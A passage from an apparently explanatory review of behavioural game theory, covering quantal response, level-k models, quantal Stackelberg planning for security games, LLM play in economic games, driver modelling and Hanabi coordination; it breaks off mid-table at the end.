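*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on data that included the choices of more than 6,000 people in economic games. General-purpose models predicted the average response fairly well but still underestimated how much people vary. Models trained specifically on behavioural data preserved more of this variation but were often worse at predicting individuals.

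How much an AI needs to account for differences between people depends on the task. In a large beauty contest game, it can win by predicting only the average guess. When cars merge, the danger comes from the minority of drivers who go when they should yield, and a self-driving car may overlook them if its model treats drivers as too similar.

### Estimating λ for a language model

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, estimated precision and depth of reasoning together for 22 language models in 13 games. In their model, called truncated QRE, a level-k player has

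λ_k = γk,

so level-0 players choose at random and level-3 players respond to payoffs three times as strongly as level-1 players. The average level is τ, as in the cognitive hierarchy, so the average λ is γτ. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came out ahead in most games, though some smaller models matched or beat them in others. Because a higher level also means a higher λ, a high score for reasoning can come from choosing precisely as well as from thinking further ahead. Jia and colleagues fitted γ and τ separately to each game, so their results don't show whether an estimate from one game would predict a model's play in another.

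Estimates like these can also be wrong because moves were recorded incorrectly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own study of 1,855 games between seven models and withdrew several of its main results. They had limited each response to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Models that reason at length before answering often reached the limit and returned an empty response, and the software recorded a default move as if the model had chosen it.

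In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the original study counted a failure to answer as a defection. Kimi K2 returned 1,498 empty responses out of 1,920, and the study described it as a strategic defector with a λ of 1.10. In an auction, a failure to answer counted as the equilibrium bid, so a model that didn't answer seemed to bid perfectly. In a bluffing game, it counted as not bluffing, which pulled the overall bluffing rate down to about 34%. That was almost exactly the rate the researchers had wrongly calculated as the equilibrium, and they had reported that the models were converging to it.

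The bluffing game gives each player a secret number from 1 to 6. Players claim to have that number or a higher one, and also decide which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Five models had given enough real answers for Pechon-Elkins and Chun to re-estimate λ:

| Model | λ in the bluffing game |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 |
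| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 |

Even the corrected values are hard to interpret as measures of rationality. The fits still used a payoff formula from the first version of the study, which differs from the payoffs the AIs received. A simpler model that gave each AI its own fixed bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as any version of QRE tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fitted λ for the same five AIs was practically zero. They cooperated about nine times in ten, which no positive λ can explain if the formula favours defecting.

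The presentation of the rules also mattered. When the researchers replaced the story about claims and challenges with a drier description of the same incentives, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate on low numbers rose from 8% to about 66%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%. The new descriptions also displayed the permitted claims differently, so removing the story may not have caused the rise. Either way, a λ estimated from one description of a game could be badly wrong for another.

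Temperature creates a further difficulty. A language model picks each token with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. If its score for an action were c times the action's payoff, its choices would follow the logit rule exactly, with

λ = c/T.

Halving the temperature would then double λ, so an operator could make the AI look twice as rational without changing how it evaluates its options. Because λ also depends on the unit of the payoffs, Pechon-Elkins and Chun don't compare their estimates with human ones.

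### Can one λ describe both a person and an AI?

Researchers usually fit logit QRE with a single λ for both players, which is a poor assumption when one chooses far more precisely than the other. In the matching-pennies game with the prize of 9, suppose a person with λ = 1 plays Row and an AI with λ = 10 plays Column. In the QRE, Row plays Up 59% of the time and Column plays Left 14% of the time. If they swap roles, Row almost always plays Up and Column plays Left 27% of the time.

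A shared λ can't reproduce either result. In the first case, a shared λ of about 3.4 gives the right figure for Left but predicts Up about 77% of the time. In the second case, no shared λ predicts Up more than 90% of the time.

Separate values of λ can fix this mismatch, but QRE would still assume that each player knows how noisy the other is. The students who expected GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 to guess 0 didn't know how noisy those models were. Zhu and colleagues tested models with "belief noise" on human play. These have a separate λ for the choices a person expects from the opponent, so they could represent such mistakes. A designer could take a person's own λ from play between people and re-estimate only the expected λ for an AI opponent. This would work only if people choose as carefully against a machine as against a person, and it wouldn't capture beliefs about the machine's goals, such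 as the expectation that it will cooperate.

### Correlated QRE

Zhao and colleagues proposed correlated QRE to predict play between people, between AIs, and between people and AIs. It builds on correlated equilibrium, in which something outside the game coordinates the players. At a merge, the coordinator could be a traffic signal that shows each driver privately whether to go or yield. The signal's instructions form a correlated equilibrium if no driver can gain on average by disobeying them.

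If a driver told to go yields instead, the driver gains 10 when the other driver is also going, but loses 2 when the other is yielding. For the driver to obey, these must not add up to a gain:

10 × P(both go) − 2 × P(only this driver goes) ≤ 0.

There is a similar condition for a driver told to yield. Zhao and colleagues call these obedience constraints. Correlated QRE relaxes them by replacing the 0 with a positive number called the slack, so players may pass up gains of a limited size. Many patterns of play then satisfy the constraints, and the model selects the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to random play. In the merging game this gives:

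| Slack | Both go | Exactly one goes | Both yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 65% | 28% |
| 1 | 16% | 57% | 27% |
| 2 or more | 25% | 50% | 25% |

With no slack, each driver goes 39% of the time, almost the same as the 38% in logit QRE with λ = 0.2. But logit QRE treats the two choices as independent and predicts that both drivers go in 14% of merges, twice as often as correlated QRE. Correlated QRE could therefore have an advantage for driving, where both drivers can see the cars' positions and speeds and use them to coordinate without a signal.

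Zhao and colleagues tested the model on the twelve games that Selten and Chmura had used with people. They also collected 201,600 decisions in these games from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. The table shows the average misfit, measured by a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies exactly:

| Players | Cases | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
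|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Two AIs | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

For play between people, correlated QRE reduces the misfit by 57%. However, it has four adjustable numbers in each game, one slack for each option of each player, while logit QRE has only λ. A close fit isn't surprising, because only three of the four outcome frequencies in each game can vary freely (all four must add up to 100%). When Zhao and colleagues allowed only one slack per game, the average misfit was 0.0072, a reduction of 23%. That version fitted better than logit QRE in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. They also scored every model on the same data they had fitted it to, so these figures don't measure how well correlated QRE would predict new play.

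Both models fit people much better than they fit the AIs. Logit QRE's misfit is about 26 times as large for two AIs as for two people. Chance variation in samples of 200 decisions would account for only about 0.0075 of it. Adding correlation barely improves the fit, so the misfit probably has another cause. Perhaps the AIs' choices don't follow payoffs the way either model assumes.

Logit QRE fits the human-AI cases better, with 11% less misfit, but no person played an AI in any of them. Zhao and colleagues constructed the cases by multiplying the frequencies with which people chose each option against other people by the frequencies with which an AI chose its options. This makes the two players' choices independent, as logit QRE assumes. The people knew nothing of an AI opponent, and the prompts didn't tell the AIs whom they were facing. The constructed cases therefore can't show whether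 people play these games differently against a machine, as the students did in the beauty contest.

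## What should an AI do when it moves first and people respond with errors?

An AI that moves first can allow for errors by weighing every reply people might make, not just their best one. In the merging game with λ = 0.2, 12% of drivers go even after the car has committed to going, so the car earns 0.57 on average instead of the 2 it would earn if every driver yielded. That is still better than the 0 it earns by yielding. If λ is below 0.16, the error rate exceeds the break-even rate of one in six, and the car does better to yield.

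A quantal Stackelberg equilibrium (QSE) is the best commitment for a first mover whose follower responds noisily. The leader chooses the strategy x that maximises

Σ P(a | x) u(x, a),

where P(a | x) is the probability that the follower chooses a after seeing x, and u(x, a) is the leader's expected payoff in that case. The probabilities usually come from the logit rule. Unlike QRE, QSE assumes that only one side makes errors, because software can calculate the leader's strategy.

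Milec and colleagues contrast QSE with quantal Nash equilibrium (QNE), in which the rational player does not use its power to commit. It plays a best response to the other player's noisy behaviour but treats that behaviour as unaffected by its own strategy. At the merge with λ = 0.2, always going and always yielding are both QNE strategies for the car. A driver who expects the car to yield goes 60% of the time, and the car's best response to that is to yield. The car then earns 0, although it could have earned 0.57 by committing to go.

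### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets, worth 4 and 1. An attacker who hits the unguarded target takes its value, and one who hits the guarded target gets nothing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever the attacker gains, the defender loses.

If the guard stands at the first target with probability x, attacking that target earns 4(1 − x) on average, and attacking the second earns x. A perfect attacker picks the target that earns more, so the defender does best by making the two payoffs equal, at x = 0.8. The defender then loses 0.8 on average whatever the attacker does. Because the game is zero-sum, this strategy is both the Nash and the Stackelberg solution for the defender.

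Now suppose the attacker follows the logit rule with λ = 1. At x = 0.8 both targets look equally good, so half the attacks fall on each. Raising x by one percentage point reduces the loss from an attack on the first target by 0.04 and increases the loss from an attack on the second by 0.01. With attacks split evenly, the average loss falls by 0.015. A perfect attacker would then always attack the second target, but the noisy attacker shifts toward it only gradually, so the defender can keep lowering the average loss by raising x to about 0.93. At that point 66% of attacks fall on the second target, and the average loss is 0.71.

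In the QNE, the guard always protects the first target. The attacker still attacks it 27% of the time, so guarding it saves 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 on average, while guarding the second target would save only 0.73. Always guarding the first target is therefore a best response to the attacker's current behaviour. But this calculation leaves out how the attacker would react to a change. If the guard protected the second target slightly more often, the attacker would attack the first more often, and the guard would still nearly always be there.

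| Plan | Time at the first target | Loss to an attacker with λ = 1 | Loss to a perfect attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash and Stackelberg | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Quantal Stackelberg | 93% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Quantal Nash | 100% | 0.73 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the effect of using the wrong model. The QSE plan lowers the defender's loss by 0.09 if the attacker is as noisy as the defender thinks, but raises it by 0.13 if the attacker is perfect. If every attacker is either perfect or has λ = 1, the QSE plan is better only when fewer than about 42% are perfect. The estimate of λ doesn't have to be exact, though, because guarding the first target 93% of the time beats the 80% plan against any logit attacker with a λ below about 2.1.

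A defender who is unsure how accurately attackers choose can also plan for a mixture. If a quarter of attackers respond perfectly and the rest have λ = 1, the best plan guards the first target about 90% of the time. Once 60% respond perfectly, the best plan again guards it 80% of the time.

In larger games, a strategy designed for an opponent who makes errors can lose much more to a perfect one. Milec and colleagues tested several strategies in a version of Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, with almost 100 million possible sequences of play. Against a simulated logit opponent, an approximate Nash strategy beat the value of the game, which is what two perfect players would get, by 1.19. A QNE strategy beat it by 2.36. But a perfect opponent could have taken 4.05 from the QNE strategy and only 0.12 from the Nash strategy. Their compromise method assumes that the opponent responds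 noisily some of the time and perfectly the rest. It won 2.41 against the noisy opponent and could have lost 3.85 to a perfect one, so it reduced the risk only slightly in this game.

### Why the better plan is harder to find

A QSE plan is by definition the best commitment against the assumed follower, so it never earns less against that follower than a QNE or Nash plan. A QNE plan, however, can do worse than a Nash plan against the noisy player, and Milec and colleagues proved that for every λ there is a zero-sum game in which it does.

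QSE is harder to compute in practice. A small change in the leader's strategy shifts all the follower's probabilities, so the leader's expected payoff can have several peaks. In one game from the same study, the leader has only two options and the follower has four, yet the payoff has three peaks. A program that climbs from a random starting point may stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The best commitment can even include an option that is worse for the leader whatever the follower does, because including it can reduce what the follower loses by making mistakes, which makes them more common.

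In single-round games, fast exact methods for finding a QSE exist only for a few special cases. In sequential games with hidden information, finding one is NP-hard even when the game is zero-sum, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Finding a QNE isn't easy in theory either, since even in single-round games it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game. But algorithms that repeatedly adjust a strategy to reduce regret seem to reach a QNE reliably. They did so in more than 20,000 test games, although nobody has proved that they always will. They also worked on Goofspiel, which was far too large for the QSE method.

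Designers of small systems can avoid much of this difficulty. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes a game-playing AI that approximates QSE by trying a grid of candidate strategies, which is enough when each player has few actions. The problem becomes harder again if the leader doesn't know the follower's payoffs and has to learn them from noisy choices. *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) addresses this case.

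### Testing the plans on people

Most experiments on this question come from research on airport security. Los Angeles International Airport used a program called ARMOR to randomise its patrols. The program assumed that attackers would watch the patrols, work out the probabilities and choose the best target without error. To test alternatives, researchers built an online game in which three guards protect eight gates. Players choose one gate to attack after seeing, for each gate, the chance that it is guarded, their reward if it isn't and their penalty if it is.

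*Improved Computational Models of Human Behavior in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) introduced a planner called BRQR, short for "best response to quantal response". It estimates λ from earlier players' choices and searches for the guard probabilities that do best against a logit attacker. The defender's expected payoff can have many peaks, so the search isn't guaranteed to find the best plan.

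A larger study by Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, compared BRQR with several other planners on seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 people facing each plan. BRQR did significantly better than a planner designed for perfect attackers on six sets, and better than COBRA, the previous leader, on five. It also beat a planner designed for the worst possible attack on all seven.

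COBRA protects the defender against any choice nearly as good for the attacker as the best one, but largely ignores choices outside that range. In one set of payoffs, its plan left a gate unguarded because an attacker could win only 1 point there. But 14% of people chose that gate, where the point was guaranteed, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

BRQR's advantage came from predicting how attackers who didn't choose the best gate would spread across the others. It did not come from guessing the most popular gate more often, since under quantal response the most likely gate is always the one a perfect attacker would choose, and 67% of choices went elsewhere. Yang and colleagues did not use level-k reasoning because the attacker sees the guard probabilities and doesn't need to guess what the defender will do. That argument would not hold for a driver who doesn't notice or doesn't believe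 the car's commitment.

*Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantal planning was first used in the field by PROTECT, a system for patrolling US ports.

### Planning without a model of the attacker

Robust optimisation is the main rival to behavioural modelling. The planner sets a limit on how bad the results of a mistake can be, instead of estimating how likely each mistake is. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the follower may choose any option within δ of the best payoff, and the leader plans for whichever of those options is worst for the leader. This requires much less knowledge of the follower than a quantal model does, but Gan and colleagues proved that even approximating the solution very closely is NP-hard.

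A fixed cutoff can also give odd results because it can't represent a driver who makes a mistake 12% of the time. When the car commits to going, a driver who goes too gets 10 less than one who yields. With δ = 5, the robust plan excludes this mistake, and the car's expected payoff is 2. If δ is raised to 11, the mistake is treated as certain and the car yields.

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2012), Pita, John and colleagues avoided the cutoff with a planner called MATCH, which lets the defender's possible loss grow with the amount the attacker gives up. If an attacker gives up 2 points by choosing a worse gate, the defender can end up at most 2β points below its planned payoff. With a very large β, MATCH gives the standard Stackelberg plan, and with β = 0 it gives the best worst-case guarantee. Pita and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, without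 tuning it.

In the example with one guard and two targets, MATCH would choose x = 0.8 for any β. That game is zero-sum, so an attacker's mistake can't hurt the defender and MATCH has no loss to limit. MATCH matters when a mistake can hurt both sides, as it can at the merge. In the airport experiments, a gate could be worth far more to the defender than to the attacker.

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR on 104 sets of payoffs, in 8,823 games played by 363 people. MATCH did significantly better on 44 sets and BRQR on 6, with no significant difference on the other 54. They therefore state that MATCH did as well or better in over 90% of settings. But only 25 to 42 people played most of the sets, so some real differences in both directions probably went undetected.

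BRQR's model of the attacker was often wrong. A statistical test rejected its predicted distribution of attacks on 83 of the 100 sets tested. Pita and colleagues then retested BRQR on 15 sets, with a new λ estimated separately for each. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39. MATCH remained significantly better on eight sets, the other seven showed no significant difference, and the test rejected the new predictions on all 15. The retest was somewhat biased against BRQR, because all 15 sets came from those where MATCH had already done better.

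### A better account of what attracts attackers

The poor fit could mean that people don't respond noisily to payoffs, or that BRQR used the wrong payoffs. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, tested the second possibility in 2013. They kept the logit rule but replaced each gate's expected payoff with a simple score:

score = −9.85 × (chance that the gate is guarded) + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty,

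where the penalty is a negative number. They estimated the weights from 33 people's choices in ten games. The model's name is subjective-utility quantal response, or SUQR.

To calculate an expected payoff, an attacker has to multiply the reward and penalty by their probabilities. The SUQR score is just a weighted sum of the three numbers on the screen, with a large weight on the chance that the gate is guarded. Raising that chance by ten percentage points lowers the gate's score as much as taking 2.7 points off its reward. Yang and colleagues had already found that a planner did better in some games if it gave extra weight to people's attraction to the least guarded gate.

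On 100 sets of payoffs, SUQR's predictions passed a statistical test 51% of the time, compared with 8% for plain quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the score lowered the pass rate to 44%.

A planner based on SUQR then beat MATCH. The table counts the sets of payoffs on which each method was significantly better, out of 22 in each trial:

| Trial | SUQR planner better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
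|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 gates, improved MATCH | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The improved version of MATCH measured the attacker's sacrifice with the SUQR score and used SUQR's predictions to help choose β. Its results were close to the SUQR planner's. Much of the original 13-to-1 advantage therefore seems to have come from knowing what attracts attackers, which can help a robust planner as well as a quantal one. But with this information, MATCH relies on a model of people, which it originally avoided.

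The 27 experts had served in an elite unit of Israeli military intelligence. They played more precisely than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but were still far from perfect. Against them, the SUQR planner, with weights estimated from ordinary players, did better than a planner that assumes perfect attackers on all 22 sets, and significantly better on 19. Its smaller advantage over MATCH suggests that a model is less useful when the people change. This is consistent with the larger game, where new weights estimated from 388 choices raised the number of significant wins from 8 to 11.

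All these players were playing for small sums of money and knew the exact probability that each gate was guarded. Real attackers have to estimate those probabilities, and those who attack repeatedly can learn from earlier attempts.

### When the follower is indifferent

Some of the benefit of quantal planning has little to do with human error. In the guard example, suppose the second target is still worth 1 to the attacker but is worth 3 to the defender. At x = 0.8 the attacker is indifferent between the targets, but the defender loses 0.8 on average from an attack on the first and 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from an attack on the second. Standard Stackelberg analysis assumes the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, so it recommends x = 0.8 and predicts a loss of 0.8. If the attacker tosses a coin instead, the expected loss is 1.6.

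The usual defence of this assumption is that the leader can break the tie with a tiny change, but this works less well against an attacker who makes errors. If the guard stands at the first target 79% of the time, attacking it becomes better than attacking the second by only 0.05. A perfect attacker then chooses the first target, and the defender's loss is 0.84, close to the prediction. But even an attacker with a λ of 10 would choose the second target 38% of the time, which raises the loss to 1.42. The best plan against that attacker is to guard the first target only about 75% of the time, which makes it clearly more attractive and brings the loss down to 1.09.

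Such ties are common because the standard method creates them. To reduce its loss, the defender keeps adding protection to the target it wants the attacker to choose, and stops only when the attacker is about to choose another target. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost every game, if the best Stackelberg commitment involves randomising, the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. Zero-sum games are an exception, which is why the tie in the original guard example did no harm. Such a tie almost never occurs when the best commitment is a single fixed action.

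Rahman and colleagues measured the effect in August 2026 in a simulated computer network, where a defender randomises where it places decoys and an attacker picks a machine. Real networks contain many identical machines, which create more ties. They proved that against an attacker whose λ approaches infinity, the standard calculation overstates the defender's payoff by the difference between the best and the average of the tied outcomes. In the guard game with the extra value on the second target, that difference is 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.8.

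In the main network of 16 machines, the standard plan made five machines equally attractive to an attacker, and its predicted payoff for the defender was −76.92. Simulated logit attackers split their attacks almost evenly among the five, and the payoff was about −77.4. The quantal plan protected almost the same machines with almost the same probabilities, but it did slightly better because it accounted for this split. With an older system for scoring the severity of security flaws, the defender's payoff ranged from −63.1 to −91.7 depending on which of the tied machines was attacked. The standard plan's predicted payoff was the best of these, −63.1, but it earned about −80.

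Across four such games, Rahman and colleagues tested every pairing of six assumed values of λ with six true ones. The quantal plan did better in all 144 cases, even when the assumed λ was wrong by a factor of 100. They also report gains of 46% to 175% across 25 variations of the game's settings. Every attacker in these tests was simulated, so the results don't show how the plans would do against people. The percentages also depend on where zero falls on the payoff scale. In the main network, the quantal plan's advantage was at most 0.49 points, on a loss of about 77.

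The plan also did fairly well against attackers who didn't follow the logit rule. In simulations with 18 attackers of various kinds, a fixed quantal plan did better than the standard plan against 12, about equally well against two and slightly worse against four. Those four usually or always attacked the single target they judged best, which is close to the behavior the standard plan is designed for.

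A more rational attacker wasn't always more dangerous. In a smaller network of eight machines, the defender's best payoff was −47.3 against an attacker with λ = 0.1, −51.2 at λ = 0.5 and −48.9 against a perfect attacker. So when the two sides value things differently, planning for a perfect opponent is not always the cautious choice.

The λ that the defender assumed hardly mattered in these networks, but λ does matter in the merge. The driver there strictly prefers to yield to a committed car, so there is no tie to correct, and the result depends on how often drivers make a costly mistake. With λ = 0.1 instead of 0.2, the driver goes 27% of the time, and a car that commits to going loses 1.2 on average instead of gaining 0.57. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a planner unsure of λ can maximise the average payoff over the plausible values. If 0.1 and 0.2 are equally likely, going loses 0.33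 on average, so the car should yield.

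## Do the models hold up in long and repeated interactions?

Quantal response and level-k reasoning both extend to interactions with many moves, but their parameters vary in these interactions. In traffic recorded at one intersection, the fitted λ varied about fourteenfold between driving situations. In a security game that ran for weeks, planners that refitted a quantal model after each round initially did worse than a plan that ignored the players' behaviour.

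### Errors at every decision

In a game with several moves, people could choose noisily among complete plans at the start, or choose noisily at each move. McKelvey and Palfrey took the second approach in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Their agent QRE treats each of a player's decisions as if a separate agent made it. Each agent responds noisily to expected payoffs and allows for the noise in all later choices, including the player's own.

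Suppose an AI car has committed to going. The driver can brake early, for a payoff of −1 because of the lost time, or wait. A driver who waits must then choose between yielding, for a payoff of 0, and going, for −10. With λ = 0.2, that driver goes by mistake 12% of the time, so waiting has an average payoff of −1.19, slightly worse than braking early. A driver who never made mistakes would always wait and then yield.

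| Model | Brakes early | Waits, then yields | Waits, then goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice among three plans | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Agent QRE | 51% | 43% | 6% |

If the driver chooses among plans, the predictions again depend on how the options are divided up. A complete plan could include what the driver would do after waiting, even if the plan is to brake early. Two plans would then involve braking early, and the logit rule would predict early braking 59% of the time. Agent QRE avoids this duplication, although splitting an option within a single decision still changes its predictions.

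The chance of a mistake also depends on how many decisions the driver makes. If a driver has a 12% chance of going by mistake at each decision and decides five times during a merge, the chance of at least one mistake is 47%. A λ estimated from one choice per merge therefore can't be reused in a model where the driver chooses every second. The 47% also assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a driver looking at the radio may make the same mistake for several seconds in a row.

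### Levels over whole policies

In a long game, a level-k player has to predict what the opponent would do in any situation that might arise. Each level therefore needs a policy, which gives the probability of every action in every state. A common framework is the Markov game, in which the current state, such as the positions and speeds of cars, contains everything that matters for what happens next. At each step, both players act, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ, which is less than 1.

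Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, show how to compute quantal level-k policies in such a game. Without their additions for attitudes to risk, the steps are:

1. Choose a level-0 policy, π₀.
2. Assume that the opponent follows π₀ in every state. The opponent is now a predictable part of the environment, so only one player has a decision to make.
3. Find the value of each state by starting from a guess and repeating V(s) = max over a of Σ π₀(b | s) [R(s, a, b) + γV(s′)] until the values settle. Here a is the player's action, b is the opponent's, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over b.
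4. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. The level-1 policy chooses a with probability proportional to exp(λQ(s, a)).
5. Replace π₀ with the level-1 policy and repeat to get level-2, and so on.

Suppose the merging game continues whenever both drivers yield, with γ = 0.9, and a level-0 driver goes 10% of the time. Going is worth 0.8 to a level-1 driver. Yielding is worth 0 in a single round. In the repeated game, the other driver also yields 90% of the time, which gives the level-1 driver another chance to go, so yielding is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.65. With λ = 2, the level-1 driver goes 58% of the time, compared with 83% in a single round. A researcher who overlooked the second chance would infer from the 58% that λ was 0.38, wrongly attributing the driver's willingness to wait to noisier choices.

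The maximum in step 3 means players plan as if they will make no mistakes later. In the early-braking example, a driver who plans this way assigns waiting a value of 0 and waits 55% of the time, compared with 49% in agent QRE.

Tian and colleagues also replace expected payoffs with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk in which people give too much weight to small probabilities. They tested the method on simulated agents, which shows that it can be computed but not that people behave this way.

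Players can also learn about each other's levels during a game. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, propose that a player assumes the opponent has the highest level below the player's own that fits the moves so far. In a merge, for example, a level-3 driver starts by expecting the other driver to be level-2 and to go. If the other driver brakes instead, the level-3 driver concludes that the other is level-1 and can use that for the rest of the merge.

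This works less well when choices are noisy, because no move then rules out a level. With λ = 0.2, level-1 drivers go 31% of the time, and level-2 drivers who allow for that noise go 41% of the time. If both levels are equally likely at first, seeing a driver go once raises the probability that the driver is level-2 to only 57%. A single merge may not contain enough independent choices to tell the two levels apart.

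### Tests on recorded traffic

Traffic recordings show how people drive outside experiments, but not what they want. Researchers have to assume how drivers weigh progress against safety, and any error in the assumed payoffs looks like noise or shallow reasoning by the drivers.

In *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory*, Albaba and Yildiz (2020) trained simulated highway drivers one level at a time, up to level-3. They compared the policies with 2,168 drivers on the US-101 highway and 1,835 on I-80. For each situation a driver faced at least three times, they tested whether the driver's actions could have come from the model. On US-101, the better version of the model passed in 77% of situations, compared with 34% for uniformly random driving.

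This result is more impressive because the policies were not fitted to the drivers' choices. But with only three observations, a wrong model can easily pass the test. When Albaba and Yildiz required five observations, the pass rates fell to 73% for the model and about 21% for random driving. Random driving is also a weak baseline, and a model of careful drivers who never think about what others expect might have done just as well.

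Sarkar and Czarnecki (2020), in *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality*, made a more demanding comparison. They used a drone to record 3,649 vehicles at a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, and tested 25 models of drivers turning left or right. Drivers in these models first choose a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then an exact path and speed. The models fall into three groups:

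- **Non-strategic drivers** choose noisily according to the best or worst outcome each option could have.
- **Level-0 and level-1 drivers** form a mixture, in which the level-1 drivers respond noisily to the non-strategic ones.
- **Nash with quantal errors** assumes that drivers aim for a pure Nash equilibrium but sometimes miss it, with costly errors less likely. Unlike in QRE, drivers don't allow for each other's errors.

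Nash with quantal errors fitted the data best and usually predicted new choices best, whereas quantal level-k did better in the laboratory results on initial play. One likely reason is that drivers have turned at intersections thousands of times and have had many chances to learn what others do. Another is that the Nash model measures errors from whichever equilibrium is closest to the driver's choice. In the merging game, both going and yielding would count as error-free, because each belongs to some equilibrium.

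The ranking also depended on how drivers imagined the other vehicles' paths. When the models included only one typical path for each manoeuvre, Nash with quantal errors made worse predictions than all the other models.

The driving situation affected λ much more than the choice of model did. In one of the two best-fitting versions, λ averaged 28 for drivers preparing to turn left and 386 for those turning right. Some of this difference may come from the payoffs, since Sarkar and Czarnecki set the weights on progress and safety by hand. Either way, a car that used one λ for the whole intersection would badly misjudge how predictable some drivers are.

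Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki's later paper, *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021), gives level-0 drivers simple habits that respond to traffic. An accommodating driver waits if waiting seems safe enough and otherwise proceeds, while a non-accommodating driver prefers to proceed. Level-1 drivers infer the other driver's habits and safety standards from how the other car behaves, and respond to those.

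The table shows how often each model matched the recorded behaviour in 1,678 interactions from Canada and Germany:

| Model | Canada, left turns | Canada, right turns | Germany, left turns | Germany, right turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 with habits | 55% | 65% | 51% | 53% |
| Quantal level-k (λ = 0.5) | 34% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| Equilibrium with "safe enough" choices | 69% | 90% | 70% | 53% |

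The scoring favours the first and third models, which counted as a match if any safety standard made the driver's behaviour possible. Quantal level-k had to give that behaviour a probability of at least one half, which a noisy model with many options may rarely do even when its probabilities are right. The equilibrium model also needed drivers to accept very low levels of safety, which Sarkar and colleagues considered unrealistic.

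The two level-0 habits together matched every interaction. Sarkar and colleagues take this as strong support for the habits, but two opposite habits with adjustable safety standards can fit many different kinds of driving. Predicting in advance which habit a driver will follow would be a better test, but they leave open what makes drivers switch. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) still describes estimating the mix of reasoning levels from traffic data as a possible way to make simulations more realistic.

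### Level-k as a planning method for robots

Level-k reasoning can also help machines coordinate, whether or not it describes people. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Safe Multi-Agent Coordination with Reconstructed Level-k Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use it for automated vehicles that reach an intersection at the same time. Eight vehicles with 15 possible actions each have about 2.6 billion combinations of actions at every step. Their method assigns each vehicle a level, and the vehicle plans against the predicted paths of lower-level vehicles, so each vehicle solves a much smaller problem.

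Level-0 in this system is a deliberately cautious path instead of random driving, and the higher levels build on its safety margins. In simulations, the vehicles avoided collisions and planned in under a tenth of a second. The software also settles who goes first by assigning the vehicles different levels. It can't assign a level to a human driver, so these results don't show that the method would predict how a person drives.

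### Learning to cooperate in Hanabi

Work on the card game Hanabi uses level-k reasoning in a similar way. Players cooperate to lay out cards in order, for a maximum score of 25, but they see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. AI players that train only with copies of themselves often develop private codes. For example, a hint about colour might mean "discard your oldest card", which would confuse any other partner.

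Level-k training could prevent this. Random level-0 players have no code, so a level-1 player can learn only from what a hint literally says, and higher levels build on that. But *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that players trained independently with level-k and cognitive hierarchy methods still cooperated poorly.

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, made it work by training all the levels at the same time. When they trained one level after another, each new level adapted too closely to a fixed partner. A partner that is still learning behaves in more varied ways, so private codes are harder to form. Cui and colleagues also trained a final player to respond to all the levels. They tested the players with independently trained partners and with a bot that imitates people, trained on 208,974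 human games:

| Training method | Score with independently trained partners | Score with the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|
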